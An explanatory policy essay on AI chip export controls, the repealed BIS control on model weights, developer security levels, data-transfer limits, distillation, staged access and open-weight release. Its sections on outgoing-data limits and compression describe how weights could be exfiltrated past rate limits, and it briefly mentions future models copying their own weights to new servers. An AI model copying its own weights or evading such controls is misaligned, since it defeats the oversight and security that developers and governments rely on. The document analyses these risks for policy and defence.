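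How long a lead lasts depends on how fast methods improve. By Epoch AI's customs estimates, the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of an American rival's compute and relies on better methods alone to match the rival's present model:

- at a factor of 3 a year: log 7 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.8 years
- at a factor of 60 a year: log 7 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.48 years, or about 6 months

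By then the American company would have built something better. The Chinese developer could shorten the wait by buying more chips or using a larger share of its chips for one training run. It would wait longer if American companies kept their best methods secret. Export controls might therefore delay an ability by months or a couple of years, but they can't keep it out of China for good.

### From training models to running them

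A country that can train a model may still lack the chips to use it widely. If each copy of a model needs eight H100s, Horinger could run about 10,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 184,000. If the copies write software or do research, the owner of Colossus 2 gets far more work done with the same model.

Many newer models also work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. If that takes 100 times as much computing as a quick reply, a company with enough chips for 100 million quick replies a day could give only a million reasoned ones.

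Running a model makes different demands on a chip from training one. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the weights from memory again. If it must read 100 gigabytes each time, memory speed alone limits the output for a single user:

- Huawei Ascend 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes per second: 16 pieces a second
- Huawei Ascend 950DT, at 4 terabytes per second: 40 pieces a second
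- Nvidia B300, at 8 terabytes per second: 80 pieces a second

The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic on 4-bit numbers but only twice as fast at reading memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, so both offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because each time the chip reads the model's weights, it can use them for all of those users.

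If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output measured by memory speed would be 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. These shares are about three times as large as Huawei's shares measured by arithmetic. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

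A control based only on arithmetic would miss much of this, as happened with the H20 before BIS added limits on memory.

A ceiling on training compute doesn't restrict how long people run a finished model. Barnett warns that letting a model reason for longer could raise its abilities to a dangerous level and force governments to monitor how people use it. If such reasoning needed a large cluster, inspectors might already be watching the site.

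## Whether model weights can be controlled

A country short of chips can skip the training run if it gets the weights of a finished model, either because the developer publishes them or because someone steals them. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Sastry and colleagues consider weights harder to control than hardware because people can share them without giving up their own copy.

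Barnett doubts that a developer could ever prove it had deleted a model. Even tamper-proof logs of a training run would not prove this, Barnett adds, because someone might extract the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the machines. If a developer shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

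Once a copy is out, governments can only try to restrict the chips that run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes:

- 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips

Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold the model and run it, and MIRI's treaty would not require their owner to register them. Barnett also considers future models that could copy their own weights to new servers. He cites a RAND report that examined measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even those would be sure to work.

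### Export classification 4E091

The US government has tried once to control the export of weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set chip quotas and also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) describes it as the first American export control on AI models.

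According to the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), American officials wanted controls because they had concluded that better models would help malicious actors, for example by giving people without expertise instructions and troubleshooting advice for making chemical or biological weapons. They also mentioned cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

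The control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, counting any later training. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS chose compute because it considered this a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the agency believed no existing model met the conditions but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

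An exporter needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally refuse one for destinations outside a group of close allies. But companies based in the United States or those allied countries could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if the building met certain security standards. An American company could have run its model in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

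The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. In an example from Simpson Thacher, a Chinese company that had trained a model on such chips would have needed the US government's permission to transfer it to another Chinese company inside China. BIS had no obvious way to detect such a transfer.

Customs officers can't inspect a file sent over a network, so BIS sought help from companies that rent out computing power. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a database of AI policy documents, includes a warning to these companies. If they helped a customer from outside the allied group train a controlled model, there was a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature". The companies were supposed to ask about the customer's plans, and might share responsibility for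 an illegal export.

#### The exemption for open weights

BIS did not control weights that a developer had published. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) also describes this as the government's present assessment, which could change later.

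Two further exemptions followed from the first. A company could train an open model further and keep the result secret without coming under the control, provided the extra training stayed within 10^25 FLOP or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

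The second of these makes sense, because a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something better. But BIS measured strength by training compute. Suppose someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP:

- A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would become exempt, even if better methods had made it more capable than the open one.
- A closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP would stay under control, even if an efficient open model had already matched it.

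A foreign developer could also have freed American companies from the control by publishing the weights of a large enough model. The weights of a closed model well ahead of every open one would still have needed a licence, so *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

#### Removal

Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the whole Diffusion Rule that week. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department said the rule's requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The article also describes objections from chipmakers, Microsoft and the European Commission, which were mainly about access to American technology and the ranking of countries. The administration seems to have dropped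 the control on weights along with the quotas, not because anyone had shown that the control itself was a bad idea.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The repeal removed 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The Bureau presents the repeal as a formality, noting that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which means that neither the control on weights nor the chip quotas were ever tested. Its summary gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

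### Security at the developer

A licence requirement does nothing to stop a thief, who won't apply for one. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five levels of security according to the attacker each should withstand. They also estimated what such an attacker might spend on a single operation:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough budget |
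|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Attackers can, among other methods, exploit software flaws, steal credentials, bribe or plant employees, gain physical access to the machines, or tamper with equipment before it arrives. A developer has to defend against all of these because any one of them could be enough to steal the weights. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, giving few people access, and hiring outsiders to test the defences. They judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

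The advice to keep few copies of a model's weights conflicts with how companies make money from the model. To serve millions of people, a company has to load the weights onto thousands of groups of chips, often in other companies' data centres and in several countries. Each extra site adds employees, suppliers and machines to monitor.

Some developers set their security according to what their models can do. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends levels 2 to 4, with level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These measures were meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically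 targeted the company. They therefore don't cover much of what RAND's levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk and for the equipment they run on. A published policy shows what a company intends to do, but not whether its defences would work. Companies also have good reason to omit details that would help an attacker, so a regulator that wanted to check the defences would need confidential access or its own testers.

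Better security for model weights becomes more important as chip controls succeed, because a state that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model gains more by stealing one.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage, since a company can limit how fast data leave the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take:

- 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds
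- 1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 11.6 days

At a gigabyte a second, the same transfer would take about 17 minutes. A slower connection gives the company days to notice an unusual flow of data and cut it off, though it doesn't prevent theft by itself. Anthropic's 2025 measures included an early version of such limits on transfer speed.

The limit has to leave room for ordinary customers. Suppose a model sends each user 50 pieces of text a second, at about four bytes each:

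- 50 × 4 = 200 bytes per second for each user
- 10^6 ÷ 200 = 5,000 users at once within a limit of one megabyte a second

A service with a million users at once would need to send 200 megabytes a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic could copy a terabyte in under six days. A limit on each server works better than one on the whole service. A server that handles 100 users needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second, and a terabyte would take about 19 months at that speed. To go faster, a thief would have to take over many servers and send a different part of the file from each.

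Compression weakens the defence. Barnett cites a 2026 paper on this problem by Davis Brown and colleagues, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If a thief could shrink the file tenfold before sending it, an 11.6-day transfer would take about 28 hours. The thief might accept a slightly degraded model in exchange for a faster transfer.

Developers also have to move weights legitimately, for instance to a new data centre, and need a way to do so faster than the network limit allows. Anyone who can approve these faster transfers becomes a target. Network limits don't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, so developers would also have to control storage devices and physical access.

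### Access without the file

A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive only the answers. The developer decides who may use the model, for what and how much, and can change these decisions later.

Under staged access, a developer widens access to a model in steps, according to risk. It might first admit a few organisations that repair software, then other customers whose identity it has checked, and finally the public, with the model refusing more requests at each stage. Early access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use a similar model. Developers restricted the release of the strongest cyber-capable models in 2026.

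Staged access is easier to withdraw than a chip or a file. If a customer starts attacking hospitals, the developer can close the account and examine its records. But the customer may be using a stolen account or a false identity, and the developer may not recognise a harmful project if someone splits it into innocent-looking requests. Staged access also lets a private company decide which defenders get help first. A bank or government that the company leaves out has to wait, even if it faces the same attackers.

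Controlling a model's weights preserves a head start only while the weights stay secret and no open model can do the same work. Rival developers can also learn from the model's answers.

### Copying through outputs

A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The new model may be weaker than the original on tasks that the answers didn't cover.

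In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

- 16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could send that many requests in a few weeks, so a limit on each account strict enough to stop the copying would also have affected ordinary users. Anthropic would have had to notice that the accounts were connected. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House committee on competition with China.

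Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter chip controls, so each had an interest in making the claim. The account records that would support it are private. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result, because their developers also have skilled engineers and other sources of data.

Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against distillation. At 6,000 bytes each, or about a thousand words, 16 million answers would total 96 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, and they would leave through the service that the company sells. A developer can check identities more strictly, look for groups of accounts that behave alike and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training, but each of these measures makes the service less convenient for honest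 customers. Classification 4E091 would not have helped much either, because it covered weights, not answers, and a distilled model might well take less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, points out that users can also get around a released model's safeguards by training it a little further or wording requests cleverly. Clever wording sometimes works on closed models too, but their developers can correct the weakness for everyone at once, while anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can ignore the correction.

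Supporters of open release reply that the same freedom makes these models useful. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how the models work, and small companies can adapt them cheaply. Countries that worry about depending on American companies get a model that no one else can switch off. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

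Much of the dispute is about what a release adds to the tools people already have. A new model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one, but the first open model with a given dangerous ability adds much more. Opponents of restriction can therefore be right that most releases add little danger and still be wrong about the first model with such an ability.

How long closed models stay ahead is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using its own index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. The estimates use different tests, so the fall from a year to three months may partly reflect the change of method. Both 2025 estimates predate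 the models of 2026.

The true gap between open and closed models could be larger than such figures suggest, because developers may tune open models to do well on familiar tests and companies may have stronger closed models that they haven't released. Even so, a lag of three to eight months would give defenders little time to repair old software in hospitals or power stations. It would also limit the benefit of securing weights, since a rival could publish a comparable model within the year even if a company guarded its own weights perfectly.

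*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course, in which a rigorous assessment of each model's risks would determine how openly it is released. A developer might publish a weaker model outright but offer a stronger one only through its own servers. The report found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release a model, and large differences in safety practice between developers and countries. Tiered release could keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only with wide agreement. An American rule could stop an American company from publishing a model, but a developer in another country could still release a comparable one, which people everywhere could download the same day.
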